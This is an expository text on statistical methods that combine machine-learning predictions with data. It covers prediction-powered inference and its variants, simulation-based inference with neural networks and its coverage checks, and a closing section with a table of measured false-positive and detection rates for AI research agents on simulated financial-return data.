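The best-known application asks whether chemical modifications are more common in disordered regions of proteins. The usual measure is the odds ratio. If μ₁ is the share of modified residues that lie in disordered regions, and μ₀ the share of unmodified ones, it is

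$$\frac{\mu_1/(1-\mu_1)}{\mu_0/(1-\mu_0)}.$$

An odds ratio above 1 means that modified residues are disordered more often than unmodified ones. Small errors in the predicted shares of disordered residues can distort the ratio badly. If 30 per cent of modified residues and 20 per cent of unmodified residues are disordered, the odds ratio is 1.7, but predicted shares of 35 and 15 per cent would give 3.1.

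An earlier study had computed the odds ratio from AlphaFold-based predictions of disorder for hundreds of thousands of residues. Low AlphaFold confidence scores often mark disordered regions. Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 residues from that study with known labels, then repeatedly chose some at random as the labelled set and hid the labels of the rest. They built a 97.5 per cent PPI interval for each of the two shares and combined the endpoints to get a 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio. PPI needed 316 labels to show that the odds ratio was above 1, while the classical method needed 799. The interval from the raw predictions overestimated the odds ratio.

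They ran the same kind of comparison on five other problems:

| Question | Labels needed with PPI | Labels needed without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Are modified residues more often disordered? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Is the median expression level of a yeast gene above 5? | 764 | 900 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |
| Health insurance analysis | 5,569 | 6,653 |
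| Income analysis | 177 | 282 |

The savings range from 15 to 60 per cent. In all six problems, the interval from raw predictions did not contain the true value. The labelled items were drawn at random from the dataset, which guaranteed that the method's main assumption held.

### Weighting the predictions

A poor model widens the PPI interval, as the worked example showed. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic therefore proposed PPI++, which multiplies the predictions by a weight λ:

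$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i)\Big), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_f^2}.$$

The estimate starts from the average of the labels and adjusts it if the model's predictions differ on average between the labelled and unlabelled items. If the model flags a smaller share of the labelled residues than of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample probably contains too few residues with the feature, and the adjustment raises the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The best value, λ\*, is zero when predictions and truth are uncorrelated, so using it would reduce the half-width in the last row of the first table from 0.059 to 0.044.

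If N is much larger than n, the variance at the best λ is approximately σ²(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and true values. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses this to plan studies, estimating that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². For a yes-or-no classifier, ρ depends on how common the feature is and how often the classifier is right for items with and without it. In the residue example ρ² is 0.59, so a model with 91 per cent accuracy reduces the number of labels needed by only 59 per cent. With 500 labels and a million predictions, the half-width of the confidence interval is 3.5 points from labels alone, 2.6 with the original method and 2.3 with the best λ (0.69). No method that uses only the classifier's yes-or-no output can do better in large samples.

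The relevant correlation is between the predicted and observed values of the quantity under study. Estimating an average change, such as the effect of a treatment on the same patients, requires a model that predicts the changes well. Chen and colleagues point out that the correlation for changes can be much lower or higher than the correlation for individual measurements. For example, AlphaFold 3's predicted changes at mutated sites had a correlation of about 0.55 with the observed changes. By the rule of thumb, these predictions would save about 30 per cent of the labels in a study of the average change, however accurate the rest of the structure is.

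### When a few labels must also set the weight

In large samples, PPI++ is never worse than using the labels alone. But scientists most want help from predictions when they have few labels, and they must estimate λ from those same labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the exact cost for the mean. If predictions and true values follow a joint normal distribution and N is very large, PPI++ has a lower variance than the labels alone only if

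$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

PPI++ has a lower variance than an estimate from the labels alone if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 0.24 with 20 labels, or 0.10 with 100. If the correlation is zero, its variance is about 5 per cent higher with 20 labels. This increase is modest, and most models that a scientist would consider using exceed the threshold.

The effect on the intervals is more serious, because the usual variance formula treats the estimated λ as if it were known in advance. The formula always gives a narrower interval than labels alone would, even when the true variance is larger, so a scientist cannot tell from the width whether the predictions helped. Mani and colleagues drew small samples from the AlphaFold data, where predictions and labels have a correlation of 0.81. With 20 labels, the PPI++ intervals covered the true mean only 87 per cent of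 the time, less often than intervals from labels alone.

Cross-fitting fixes this by splitting the labels in half, using each half to choose the λ for the other, and averaging the two estimates. The resulting estimate is unbiased and had better coverage in the AlphaFold test. However, the correlation threshold is higher because each λ comes from only half the labels. With 20 labels and normal data, the correlation must exceed 0.35. On the AlphaFold data, cross-fitting gave a smaller error than the labels alone only with about 20 or more labels.

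### Putting labels where the model is weak

PPI++ uses one weight λ and one average correction for all items, although most models are better in some regions than in others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an extreme example in which Y is X plus noise, X has mean 1, and the model predicts (X − 1)² − 1. The prediction is positively correlated with Y when X is above 1 and negatively correlated when X is below 1. These effects cancel, so the overall correlation is zero and the best λ is 0. If the scientist uses the predictions only for items with X above 1, the variance falls by up to 16 per cent. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to the labelled and the unlabelled items.

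Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis (2025), in *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference*, divide the data into regions and correct the predictions in each one separately. They use a decision tree to choose regions within which the errors are as similar as possible, and weight each correction by its region's share of the unlabelled items. If a model's predictions are 0.1 too high for half the items and 0.1 too low for the rest, a single correction averages to zero and leaves these errors as noise, while a separate correction for each half removes them.

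On the AlphaFold data, with phosphorylation as the modification, this method's intervals for the odds ratio were 18 to 21 per cent narrower than those of PPI++ with 400 to 800 labels. PPI++ would need about 50 per cent more labels to match them. On five other datasets the intervals were 4 to 17 per cent narrower. Coverage stayed at the intended level in these tests, but the theorem holds only for large samples. Kher and colleagues also set the depth of the trees by hand for each dataset.

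A scientist who has not yet collected the labels can also choose which items to label. In active inference, each item i in a pool of N has a known probability π of being labelled, which is higher where the model is less certain. With ξ equal to 1 for labelled items and 0 for the others, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(X_i) + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\Big].$$

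An item with a 10 per cent chance of being labelled stands for ten similar items, so its error counts ten times. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but a large error in a confident prediction can then distort it.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* reduces this risk by fitting a smooth curve from the model's uncertainty to the labelling probability, chosen to minimize the variance of the final estimate. In its test on the AlphaFold data, every method that used predictions had an effective sample size at least twice the number of labels it collected, not counting the 1,000 labelled residues used to train the model of disorder. With fewer than about 500 labels, the confidence intervals from methods that chose which residues to label sometimes covered the true odds ratio less than the intended 90 per cent of the time. On breast cancer images, where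 the model was much weaker, labelling in proportion to uncertainty did no better than labelling at random without predictions, but OPAL still did better.

### Reusing the training data

The theorem for PPI requires that the model did not learn from the labelled items. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested what happens when it did, using 46,418 observations of housing prices. They estimated how price depends on income, night-time lights and road length, and trained a model to predict the price. One version of the model was trained on data that included the 1,000 labelled observations later used to correct its predictions, and the other was trained only on separate data. The table shows how often the 90 per cent intervals of PPI++ contained the true coefficients in 200 runs.

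| Training data | Intercept | Income | Lights | Road length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate observations | 88% | 89% | 89% | 95% |
| The same, plus the 1,000 labelled ones | 47% | 51% | 54% | 88% |
| 4,600 separate, plus the 1,000 labelled ones | 73% | 83% | 70% | 93% |
| 23,000 separate, plus the 1,000 labelled ones | 92% | 92% | 92% | 93% |

A model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data, so a rectifier computed from the training data misses much of the error on the unlabelled items. In the second row, the interval for income was about a third as wide as the one from labels alone, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a success. Tuning λ did not help, because the predictions looked excellent on the labelled data. The damage was slight when the reused labels were a small part of the training data.

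Researchers without a separate training set can use cross-prediction. They divide the labelled data into, say, five parts, train five models that each leave out one part, and correct each model's predictions with the part it has not seen. This restores the validity of the intervals but may not make them narrower. With income, lights and road length as the only inputs, Song and colleagues found that cross-prediction gave intervals about as wide as those from labels alone, and sometimes wider. Adding an input strongly related to the price made them much narrower. In the simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), however, models that learned from the labelled data did better than the labels alone in every setting, as long as the analysis split the sample or adjusted the variance for the reuse. A crude prediction rule, such as a step function, could do worse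 than using no predictions.

The training data of a public model may be hard to identify. For example, a scientist who corrects AlphaFold's predictions with published crystal structures needs to know which of those structures AlphaFold was trained on.

### Labels that are not a random sample

PPI also assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the population. If they are not, the model's average error on them can differ from its average error on the rest. In the residue example, suppose residues with the feature are twice as likely to be labelled as those without it. A third of the labelled residues then have the feature, so the labels alone give an estimate of 33 per cent. The model's average error on the labelled residues is 5 points instead of 7, so PPI gives 22 per cent. The predictions remove most of the bias, but the interval around 22 per cent does not include the uncertainty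 from the bias that remains.

Song and colleagues created this problem in the housing data by making expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label. Every method they tried was biased, including the analysis of labels alone, and the bias generally grew as expensive houses became more likely to be labelled. Real data can have the same problem, for example if a study of protein disorder lacks labels for disordered proteins because they are harder to measure.

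If the chance that an item is labelled depends only on its known features, the scientist can correct for uneven labelling by weighting the prediction error on each labelled item by one over that chance, as in active inference. When the chances have to be estimated, some methods stay valid if either the estimated chances or the predictions are right. If the chance depends on the unknown value itself, no weighting based on the known features works.

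The data can reveal that the labelled sample is unrepresentative, but not reliably. In the residue example, the model flags 38 per cent of the labelled residues but 27 per cent of all residues, which shows that the labelled ones are unusual. A weaker model might show no difference. Song and colleagues consider the assumptions about random labelling and separate training data largely untestable, and recommend justifying them from the study design. They also advise reporting the labels-only result next to the PPI result, and warn that a narrower interval is not evidence that the model is accurate.

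Even with a random sample, intervals can be misleading if the method treats related items as independent. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) examines frames from broadcasts, where frames from the same broadcast resemble each other. PPI++ with the standard formula treated the frames as independent, so its intervals were a third to a sixth as wide as they should have been and contained the true value in only 25 to 54 per cent of runs. A version that measures the variation between broadcasts raised this to 93 to 95 per cent in all settings but one, where few broadcasts had labels and coverage was 88 per cent. Residues from the same protein probably resemble each other too, so 316 residues from 20 proteins would carry less information than 316 from different proteins.

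### Roots in survey sampling

Survey statisticians developed the basic estimator decades before machine learning made it popular. They often know something about every member of a population, such as a household's size and address, but can interview only a sample. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the formula for the mean to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. The difference estimator averages a working model's predictions over the population and adds the average residual from the sample, exactly as PPI does. PPI++ corresponds to the generalized regression estimator, with λ as the slope from a regression of the true values on the predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work in 2023. Their contribution was mainly to extend the idea to many other quantities and to models that nobody can interpret.

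Mani and colleagues note that Lavenberg and Welch had already derived, for normal data, the penalty in the no-free-lunch result in 1981, while studying a technique for reducing noise in simulations. Mani and colleagues added exact results for other distributions.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) brings the method back to surveys. It combines a survey with a much larger file of people whose characteristics are known but who did not answer the questions. A model predicts their answers, and the real respondents' answers are used to correct for errors in the predictions. The paper uses a version of the method with survey weights because some groups are more likely to take part than others.

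Some survey methods need no labels from the target population. Song and colleagues describe one, by Kim and colleagues, that instead requires the model's predictions to be well calibrated in that population. It can help where no one can draw a random sample, but without labels from the target population, nobody can check this calibration.

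## Inferring physical parameters with simulators and neural networks

Prediction-powered inference needs gold-standard labels, which are unavailable for some quantities. For example, physicists infer the masses of two colliding black holes from their gravitational waves, but they cannot check the result against a direct measurement. They can, however, simulate what a detector would record for any masses they choose, and simulation-based inference relies on such simulations.

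### Training a network on simulated data

The scientist draws a parameter θ from a prior distribution p(θ), runs the simulator to produce artificial data x, repeats this thousands or millions of times, and trains a neural network on the resulting pairs (θ, x). *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) describes three quantities that the network can learn.

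In neural posterior estimation, the network outputs a distribution q(θ|x) that approximates the posterior p(θ|x). Training minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(\theta_i \mid x_i),$$

the log-loss on the parameters that produced each simulated dataset. The scientist never needs to know a correct posterior, because each θᵢ is a single random draw from the correct posterior for xᵢ. One draw reveals little, but the network combines the draws from many similar datasets. A network that memorizes its training pairs fails badly, because it puts all its probability on one value of θ and ignores the others that fit the data.

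Neural likelihood estimation learns the likelihood, p(x|θ). The scientist then multiplies it by the prior and draws samples from the result.

Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to distinguish matched pairs of θ and x from pairs that the scientist has shuffled. If the classifier gives a pair the probability d of being matched, then

$$\frac{d}{1-d} \approx \frac{p(\theta \mid x)}{p(\theta)}.$$

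A d of 0.8 means that the data make this value of θ four times as probable as it was under the prior.

A trained posterior network can analyse each new observation with almost no further computation. Sequential methods instead target one observation. After each round of training, they draw new parameters from the current posterior estimate, so they run fewer simulations at parameter values that the observation has already made implausible.

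A simple case with a known answer helps to test these methods. Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator adds normal noise with standard deviation 1 to θ to produce a single measurement x. The exact posterior is then normal with mean x/2 and standard deviation 0.71. For a measurement of 2, a good network should output 1 ± 0.71.

### Expected coverage and the rank check

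In most real problems nobody knows the exact posterior, so scientists test the network on new simulations. Expected coverage is the share of simulated cases in which the network's credible region contains the true parameter. For a credible region R(x) that holds 1 − α of the network's probability, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \in R(x)\}\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\theta_i \in R(x_i)\}.$$

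If a network in the example outputs the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.71, its 90 per cent regions contain the true parameter only 76 per cent of the time.

Simulation-based calibration tests the whole distribution with ranks:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Draw several samples, say nine, from the network's posterior for those data.
3. Count how many of the nine lie below the true parameter. This rank is between 0 and 9.
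4. Repeat this for many simulations and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the network's posterior is exact, the true parameter and the nine samples are ten independent draws from one distribution. Each rank is then equally likely, by the same argument that proves the coverage theorem for conformal prediction. In 1,000 simulations, each rank should occur about 100 times. For the network with a standard deviation of 0.5, ranks 0 and 9 would each occur about 167 times, because the true value lies outside the range of the samples too often. If the network's estimates are too high on average, low ranks are too common.

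Both tests average over all simulated observations, so errors for different observations can cancel. Even a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes both tests. In the example, its 90 per cent interval is always ± 1.64, compared with ± 1.16 for the exact posterior. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) found a similar problem in a model of brain activity. For one parameter, the coverage and ranks were about right, but the estimates predicted the true value worse than a constant guess.

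The Dark Energy Survey's coverage test used simulations of 791 possible universes, each with four nearly independent patches of sky. The researchers excluded each universe from training before testing on it. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* also describes a test for systematic errors and a comparison of the real data with simulations. The team reran all three tests after seeing the real results and amending its code. Only the coverage test's results changed more than marginally.

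### Overconfidence in every method tested

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) was the first large comparison of expected coverage across these methods. Its seven test problems included a queue, an epidemic, a predator-prey system, a particle collision, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and the masses of merging black holes. It tested neural posterior and ratio estimation, three sequential neural methods, and two versions of approximate Bayesian computation, an older technique that keeps the parameters whose simulated data lie close to the observation.

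The experiments used between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. For each training size, five networks were trained per non-sequential method, and coverage was measured on at least 5,000 new simulations at credibility levels from 5 to 95 per cent. For the methods that handle one observation at a time, the entire procedure was repeated for 300 simulated observations, which took about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for the others.

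Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, and worse for the sequential methods, which are designed for that case. More simulations often helped but did not guarantee adequate coverage.

Sequential methods can make an early mistake worse. If the first round wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds produce few or no simulations there, so nothing corrects the error. *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling* (2026) uses a method that permanently removes excluded values, so it checks that coverage at high credibility levels is at least as high as stated.

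Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer posteriors that are too wide to ones that are too narrow. Scientists make progress by ruling out parameter values, and an overconfident posterior can rule out the true one and mislead later research. A posterior that is too wide only leaves some false values for later experiments to exclude. The usual accuracy measures don't distinguish these two errors. In one of their examples, a classifier could tell an overconfident posterior and an underconfident one from the correct posterior equally well.

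The drawback of this preference is that a very wide posterior excludes almost nothing. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how much is learned from the data, measured by the average of ln p(θ|x) − ln p(θ). In the normal example, this average is 0.35 for the exact posterior and zero for a network that returns the prior.

### Remedies for overconfidence

The remedy that takes the least computation is to recalibrate the credibility levels on new simulations. For the network with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 98 per cent region contains the true value 90 per cent of the time, so the scientist can report it as the 90 per cent region. This corrects the average coverage but cannot remove errors that differ from one observation to another.

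Averaging the posteriors of an ensemble of networks also helps, because it gives a wider distribution wherever the networks disagree. In the study by Hermans and colleagues, ensembles of five networks trained on the same simulations consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, although some ensembles remained overconfident. Giving each member a different random sample of the simulations did not always help, perhaps because each network was then trained on fewer distinct simulations.

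Balancing adds a penalty to the classifier's training in neural ratio estimation unless its average outputs on matched and shuffled pairs add up to 1. The exact classifier meets this condition, and so does one that always outputs 0.5. Arnaud Delaunoy reports in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, that balanced methods were often close to calibrated or underconfident. He also extends balancing to posterior estimation. For simulators that need a lot of computation, he uses Bayesian neural networks with a prior designed for this purpose. These networks reduced overconfidence without an extra penalty, so they can work with few simulations.

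Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, put the calibration test itself into the training loss. For each simulated case, they compute the share of posterior samples that are less probable, according to the network, than the true parameter. In a calibrated network, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method sorts the N shares in a training batch, α₁ to α_N, and adds the penalty

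$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{i}{N}-\alpha_i\Big)^2.$$

Suppose a batch of four has shares of 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60. The targets are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the penalty, which is the mean squared difference, is 0.18. Shares of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give a penalty of only 0.004. The objective must still include the usual log-loss, because a network that returns the prior also has evenly spread shares. On six test problems, the coverage and the probability given to the true parameters were as good as or better than those of earlier methods.

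Gilles Louppe, who supervised Delaunoy's thesis and worked on all these studies, also co-wrote the 2026 introduction, which lists the lack of a universal validation test as the field's most important open problem. Almost every practical test can reveal a bad posterior but cannot prove that a posterior is good. Dax and colleagues recommend combining several tests, and note that older sampling methods, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, have the same limitation because their guarantees hold only for infinitely long runs. They add that most research in the field still develops methods, and that new scientific results are comparatively rare.

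### Coverage at every true value

Even with an exact posterior, credible intervals contain the true parameter value at the stated rate only on average over the prior, whereas confidence intervals do so whatever the true value is. In the normal example, the 90 per cent credible interval is x/2 ± 1.16 and the 90 per cent confidence interval is x ± 1.64.

| True value of θ | Coverage of the credible interval | Coverage of the confidence interval |
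|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 90% |
| 1 | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 63% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 90% |

The credible interval is narrower because it uses the prior, under which values near 3 are rare. If the prior describes a real population, such as the distances of merging black holes, the interval's low coverage of rare values is a reasonable trade-off. If θ is a single unknown constant and the prior is a guess, the true value might be 3, and coverage would then be far below the stated 90 per cent. Dax and colleagues therefore favour Bayesian methods for one-off astronomical events with well-founded priors, and confidence intervals for claims of discovery in particle physics.

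### The Neyman construction

Scientists can get coverage at every true parameter value with the Neyman construction, which tests each candidate value θ separately. The tests use a statistic T(x, θ) that is large when the data x fit θ poorly, and a trained neural network can compute it.

1. For a candidate θ, simulate many datasets and compute T for each.
2. Set the cutoff c(θ) at the value that T stays below in 90 per cent of these simulations.
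3. Keep θ if T for the real data is at most c(θ), and reject it otherwise.
4. Repeat for every candidate. The values that remain form the confidence set.

The confidence set misses the true value only if the test rejects that value, which happens at most 10 per cent of the time if the cutoff is exact. In the normal example, with T = |x − θ|, the cutoff is 1.64 for every θ, and a measurement of 2.5 gives a set from 0.86 to 4.14. A poorly trained network makes the set larger but still valid, much as a poor model does in conformal prediction.

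The number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 1,000 simulations at each grid point and 20 candidate values per parameter, one parameter needs 20,000 simulations and five need 3.2 billion. Particle physicists often avoid these simulations by combining many independent collisions. If T is −2 times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between θ and the best-fitting value, its distribution approaches a known form as the number of collisions grows. For one parameter, cutoffs of 1, 4 and 9 on T give 68.3, 95.5 and 99.7 per cent confidence intervals. With few observations, these cutoffs can be wrong.

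In 2025, Trivedi and Nord called confidence sets for simulator parameters under-explored, although statisticians had already proposed several ways to compute them more efficiently. ACORE and WALDO, for example, use regression on a single bank of simulations to learn how the cutoff varies with θ. Their guarantees depend on an accurate regression, which is hard to achieve when there are many parameters.

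*RECAP* (Tang and Allen, 2026) reduces the number of simulations needed by pooling those from different parameter values whose test statistics have the same distribution. One example estimates a 20 by 20 table of numbers from a noisy copy. The size of the estimation error depends on only two summaries of the true table, so simulations of very different tables can share a cutoff. For each candidate table, the method finds simulated tables with similar summaries and uses a slightly raised quantile of their test statistics as the cutoff. With 512 pooled simulations, the 90 per cent cutoff is the 462nd smallest test statistic, the same correction as in split conformal prediction.

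They prove that the coverage at a given θ is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \Delta_\theta, \qquad \Delta_\theta = \sup_t \big|F^{\text{pooled}}_\theta(t) - F_\theta(t)\big|,$$

where F_θ(t) is the true probability that the test statistic is at most t, and the pooled version averages over the simulations used. If the two differ by at most 0.03, the 90 per cent set has at least 87 per cent coverage. Δ is zero if every pooled simulation has the right distribution. Otherwise the scientist does not know its size, so the promised coverage is only as good as the estimated quantile.

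In the table example, RECAP rejected false candidates 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.0 per cent with separate simulations for every candidate and 59.0 per cent with pooling by closeness of the tables themselves. RECAP's coverage was close to 90 per cent at the twelve true values that Tang and Allen tested. In another example, which estimated a table with missing entries, a representation learned from the raw numbers did much worse than summaries chosen from theory, so a bad choice of what to pool can undo the benefit.

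They also applied the method to human genomes, using a model with 35 parameters for the history of two populations. The learned representation reduced these to one combination, dominated by the time the populations split and the size of their oldest common ancestral population. With the other parameters fixed, the confidence sets showed that a more recent split requires a larger ancestral population.

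### When the simulator is wrong

All these checks draw their test data from the simulator, so they pass even if the simulator describes nature inaccurately. Suppose the real instrument in the normal example reads 1 unit too high, and the simulator omits this offset. The rank check and the coverage test would still give perfect results, but on real data the 90 per cent credible intervals would contain the true value only 82 per cent of the time, averaged over the prior.

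As with the straight line fitted to a curve, more data only narrow the posterior around the wrong value. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the posterior's standard deviation to 0.10, so the true value typically lies ten standard deviations from its center. The Neyman construction fails in the same way, because its cutoffs also come from the simulator.

Hermans and colleagues assumed a correct simulator and treated misspecification as a separate problem, which Dax and colleagues list as a major open challenge. Neural networks are often unreliable far from their training data, so older methods can do better when the simulator is misspecified, if scientists can evaluate the likelihood directly.

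A posterior predictive check is one of the few tests that can use the real observation. The scientist draws parameters from the posterior for that observation, simulates new data from each, and checks whether the real data look typical of the simulated data. If the real noise were twice as large as the simulated noise, 100 measurements would scatter twice as widely as expected, and the check would detect this. It would miss the constant offset, because the data would look exactly like those from a larger θ. A failed check does not show whether the network or the simulator is at fault.

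Scientists can protect against known weaknesses with nuisance parameters, which describe features of the experiment that are uncertain but not of interest. In the example, the simulator could add a random offset with standard deviation 1 to each simulated dataset. With 100 measurements, the standard deviation of the posterior would grow from 0.10 to 0.71. If the real offset were 1, the 90 per cent intervals would contain the true value 91 per cent of the time, averaged over the prior. This Bayesian approach averages over the possible offsets. Particle physicists more often use profiling, which uses the offset that best fits the data for each θ.

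Nuisance parameters work only for errors that someone has anticipated and can describe. Each one also makes the network harder to train if the physicist needs the likelihood as a function of it. Dax and colleagues describe a compromise used in particle physics because training on every combination of nuisance parameters took too much computation. Physicists learn a separate correction for each parameter, using simulations with that parameter at its standard value, above it and below it.

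### Off-shell Higgs production at ATLAS

The Higgs boson has a mass of 125 GeV, but quantum mechanics allows collisions to produce it briefly with a much larger effective mass, in which case it is called "off-shell". Comparing the rates of ordinary and off-shell production gives an indirect measurement of the boson's width, which determines its lifetime. The Standard Model predicts a width of about 4 MeV, far too small for detectors to measure directly.

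The ATLAS collaboration at CERN used neural networks for this in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H\*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024). They looked for events in which the Higgs decays into two Z bosons and then into four electrons or muons. If μ is the rate of off-shell production relative to the standard theory, the distribution of events has roughly the form

$$p(x\mid\mu) \propto \mu\,S(x) + \sqrt{\mu}\,I(x) + B(x),$$

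where S is the signal, B the background and I their interference, which is negative overall. The events that best separate two values of μ therefore differ from one pair of values to another, so no single variable is best for all of them. The earlier analysis counted events in the bins of a histogram, which treats all events in a bin alike. The new one uses networks to estimate a likelihood ratio for each event and combines the ratios.

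On the same collisions, with the same selection of events, the expected significance rose from 0.5σ to 1.3σ. This means that, if the standard theory is right, the typical probability of seeing so strong a signal without off-shell production fell from about 31 to 10 per cent. The observed significance was 2.5σ, but some of the excess over 1.3σ may be luck, so the expected value is the fairer measure of the improvement. Adding another decay channel raised the observed significance to 3.7σ. A further combination with ordinary Higgs production gave an estimated width of 4.3 MeV, with a 68 per cent interval from 2.4 to 7.0 MeV. This estimate assumes that no unknown physics affects the two kinds of production differently.

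The paper also compares the method with a histogram analysis and accounts for systematic uncertainties. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) describes the method and its diagnostic checks on simulated data. *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios* (2026) tests coverage in a case study of the same process by counting how often the intervals from 2,000 simulated experiments contain the true μ. At 68 per cent coverage, the standard error of this test is about 1 percentage point, so it can detect serious overconfidence in the network's likelihood ratios. It cannot detect a mistake in the detector simulation.

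### Correcting gravitational-wave posteriors

Gravitational-wave astronomers have an advantage over particle physicists, because they can usually calculate the likelihood of a signal for given masses and distances. They use networks mainly for speed, and can then correct the network's answer by importance sampling. They draw N parameters from the network's posterior and give each a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{p(x\mid\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i\mid x)}.$$

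Parameter values get larger weights the more the network underestimated their probability. As N grows, the weighted sample approaches the exact posterior. The average weight estimates the probability of the data under the whole model, a quantity astronomers use to compare competing models.

The weights show how good the network's answer was for this observation. The effective sample size, calculated as for reweighted calibration data, is close to N if the network is accurate. In the normal example, a network that gives a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.71 overestimates the uncertainty, but 10,000 draws from it are still equivalent to about 8,700 draws from the exact posterior. For the overconfident network with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weights have infinite variance, so a few rare draws dominate the result and the efficiency does not settle however many draws the astronomer makes.

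Importance sampling cannot recover a region that the network never samples. If two separate ranges of masses explain a signal and the network misses one, the weights can still look excellent. Dax and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the training loss becomes very large when a network gives almost no probability to a true parameter. On unfamiliar data, a network usually gets worse everywhere, which lowers the efficiency, so the astronomer can notice the problem. They call a large effective sample size one of the strongest available checks on an inference. However, a network with low efficiency can still give good estimates for individual parameters.

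Coverage tests evaluate a network on average over simulated signals, while this check applies to one real signal. It still assumes the likelihood is correct. If the likelihood misdescribes the detector noise or the shape of the wave, the corrected posterior is exact for that likelihood but can be wrong about the signal's physical parameters.

### When physicists require verification

In 2024, physicists and statisticians held two workshops on machine learning as part of PHYSTAT, a long-running programme on statistics in physics. According to the *IRIS-HEP 2026 Statistical Ecosystem Blueprint White Paper* (2026), these led to VERaiPHY, a series of reviews on how to validate machine learning in physics. The series includes the introduction by Dax and colleagues. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) summarizes when verification is essential.

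How much a network's errors matter depends on what the network does in the analysis. If it only selects or summarizes events, a poor network usually makes the analysis less sensitive but does not make the conclusion wrong. For example, physicists need more data to make a discovery if their algorithm recognizes 60 per cent of the relevant particle jets instead of 80 per cent. The discovery is still valid if they know the 60 per cent accurately and include it in the statistical model. A network that only suggests where to look can also make mistakes without invalidating the conclusion, provided that physicists test its suggestions on independent data.

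The requirements are much stricter when a network supplies part of the statistical model, such as the likelihood or a replacement for the simulator. Physicists must then include the uncertainty from the network's limited training in the final result. Even a network that only selects events can cause a false discovery if its efficiency differs between simulated and real data and the analysis does not account for the difference. This can happen if the network has learned to recognize flaws in the simulation, and tests on simulated data may not reveal the problem.

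Physicists look for such problems in control regions, sets of real data where they expect no signal. But a control region can differ from the region they search, and defining it requires assumptions about the signal. Grosso and colleagues conclude that physicists cannot fully validate a method for the unobserved situations where new discoveries lie.

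## Hypothesis tests run by AI research agents

Physicists who use a neural network for part of an analysis still choose the statistical test and set its false-positive rate. An AI research agent chooses the test, runs it and writes the conclusion. The agent's verdict is also the outcome of a statistical test, but its error rates are unknown until someone measures them. Both the false-positive rate and the detection rate, or power, matter. Power is how often the agent reports an effect that exists.

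### Error rates on simulated data

Researchers can measure both rates on simulated data because they know which datasets contain an effect. In Liu's experiment on simulated returns, each agent had 700 months of data and up to 40 calls to run code or log an analysis. It then had to say whether its model would beat the historical average over the next 360 months, which it could not see. For comparison, Liu used a corrected regression test that covered nine predictors, the agents' eight candidates plus the average return of the past year.

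| Method | Reports an effect where none exists (110 datasets) | Reports an effect where one exists (80 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Corrected regression test | 8% | 56% |

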